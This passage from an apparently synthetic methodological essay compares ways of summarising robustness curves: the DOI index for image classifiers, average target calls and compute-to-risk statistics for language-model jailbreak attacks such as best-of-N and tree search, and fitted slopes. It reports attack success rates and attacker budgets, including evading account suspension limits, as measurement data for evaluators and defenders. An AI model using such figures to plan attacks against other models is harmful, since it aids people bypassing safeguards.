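| C4 | 67.9% | 83.8% |
| C19 | 67.8% | 83.7% |
| C6 | 66.7% | 87.7% |
| I3 | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| I9 | 54.0% | 83.9% |
| I1 | 45.3% | 74.1% |

C6 ranks last of these three CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 but first on the index, with a mean distance about 5% longer than C4's. Its extra area must come from other budgets, probably larger ones. Scionis and colleagues don't list C4 and C6 among their reversals, perhaps because the two are nearly tied at 8/255.

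I9 and I3 are level at 4/255, but I9 leads by nine points on the DOI, a real difference that the leaderboard does not show. The DOI hides the difference between I3 and I1, whose curves cross beyond the reference budget. It reduces a nine-point lead and a later reversal to scores of 75.0 and 74.1, so a reader would take the models to be nearly identical.

Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the DOI depends on the pool. If someone added a third model to the ten-image example that withstood 20/255 on the first image, the frontier's area would rise to 13.2. A's score would drop to 61% and B's to 74%, but their order would stay the same because both scores are divided by that area. To deal with this dependence, they publish a fixed reference pool. The scores also depend on the strength of the attacks, although in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset the order was identical at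 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

A more serious limitation is the weight that DOI gives very large budgets. Extending one image's distance from 20/255 to 40/255 adds as much to a model's DOI as making five misclassified images correct and robust up to 4/255. On CIFAR-10, 40/255 is well past 27/255, where perfect robustness becomes impossible. The definition doesn't stop the area at the point where people change their labels, so the index needs no reference budget but counts budgets that may be meaningless. Stopping every area at a stated limit would fix this, but the evaluator would again have to defend the limit.

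A DOI also applies to one norm. C6 is first of the 20 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2.

### Summaries of effort curves

He et al. report average target calls (ATC) next to the attack success rate. ATC averages the number of calls over all requests, where a request counts as b calls if the attack first succeeds at call b, and as B calls if it never succeeds within the budget B. A lower ATC means earlier success. ATC is the counterpart of the mean distance for attack effort, and it equals the area above the success curve up to B.

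On Llama 3.1 8B with a budget of 100 calls, best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% of requests with an ATC of 27.4, and tree search succeeded on 91.5% with an ATC of 16.2. Best-of-N is therefore better by final success rate and tree search by average calls. More than half of tree search's 16.2 calls come from the 8.5% of requests that it never broke, each counted as 100. The gap in speed is wider on the requests that each attack did break, where tree search needed about 8 calls and best-of-N about 24.

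The ATC depends on B because it counts failures at the full budget, just as an area depends on its upper limit. If He and colleagues had allowed 1,000 calls and neither attack had broken anything more, tree search's ATC would have risen to about 93 and best-of-N's to about 63, reversing their order. The ATC also doesn't suit attacks with a short fixed list of prompts. An attack with eight templates stops after eight calls, so each failure would count as only eight calls. He and colleagues omit the ATC for such attacks.

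ATC is the right statistic for a testing team that needs to know how many calls to pay for when attacking thousands of requests. An operator who suspends accounts after 20 suspicious calls needs the success rate at 20 calls, which the average doesn't give.

Compute to 50% risk, a statistic from Ehghaghi and colleagues, is the counterpart of the median. It is infinite for any attack that never reaches 50% risk, so it can't be used to compare gradient search with refinement on the supervised fine-tuned Tulu 3 model, where neither attack reached that level.

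To separate such cases, Ehghaghi and colleagues calculate average efficiency by dividing the area under the risk-compute curve by the largest average compute that the attack used. As printed, the formula gives an average risk between 0 and 1, but their published values are in risk per TFLOP, so the calculation probably divides by compute once more. On the fine-tuned model, refinement scores 0.0035 per TFLOP and gradient search scores 0.0005, a sevenfold difference, although both attacks have the same listed value for compute to 50% risk.

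Average efficiency can also mislead. For the refinement attack on Qwen3-4B, the safety-trained SafeRL version scores 7.6, compared with 16.6 for the original, so it looks less than half as exploitable. But the two curves cross, which average efficiency hides just as the 50% threshold does. The statistic also falls as models grow, because each step takes more compute, so a larger model can score better without refusing any more requests. Average efficiency is most useful for ranking attacks on one model, such as when a defender is deciding which attack to work on first.

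A fitted slope summarises how fast attack success grows. Howe and colleagues' slope is the exponent a in a model where the odds of success grow in proportion to compute^a. Slopes are the natural choice for forecasting, such as estimating how much attackers will gain when computing gets ten times cheaper. However, they omit the curve's starting height, so a model with a slope of 0.5 can be easier to attack at low compute than a model with a slope of 1.

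| Attack compute, relative to the start | Success against X | Success against Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Y is harder to break than X until the attacker has a million times the starting compute, even though X's gentler slope makes it look like the better defence. A slope is useful only with at least one measured success rate and the range over which the evaluator fitted it. Biroli found that the exponent for repeated sampling kept rising with the number of attempts, so a slope from a short test may not hold in a long one.

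### Two or three stated points

A reader can't recover the accuracy at any particular budget from an index. Suppose a model has a mean distance of 8.1/255, like model A, and no image withstands more than 20/255. Its accuracy at 8/255 could be 100%, if every image had a distance of 8.1/255, or under 1%, if one image in 120 lasted until 20/255 and the rest failed at exactly 8/255. The mean and DOI would be the same in both cases.

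Accuracy at a few stated budgets is less compact but easier to use. Accuracy with no attack and at half, one and two times the customary budget would show that the two example models swap places, which the mean and the DOI do not show. A buyer can then pick the budget that matches the attacker they expect. Scionis and colleagues similarly advise practitioners to consider where along the curve robustness matters for their use. For language models, the equivalent is the attack success rate after one attempt, at the operator's limit on attempts and at perhaps ten times that limit, since an attacker may open more accounts.

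A developer who picks the stated points after seeing the results can choose ones that make the model look good, which an area does not allow. Risse and colleagues want thresholds to reflect the properties of the dataset, and setting them on that basis before testing would remove most of this freedom. Stated points can also miss a crossing between them, so they work best when they are close enough together to rule out a large reversal.

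A leaderboard with dozens of entries needs one column to sort by, and for image classifiers the most defensible choice is the area under the curve up to a justified budget. This area covers every budget up to the limit, doesn't favour inaccurate models as R does, and excludes perturbations that change what the picture shows. The leaderboard can print the stated points in the next columns. Developers can also publish the raw results, either the minimal distance for each image or the number of the first successful attempt for each goal, so that anyone can calculate the mean, the median or an area with a different limit.
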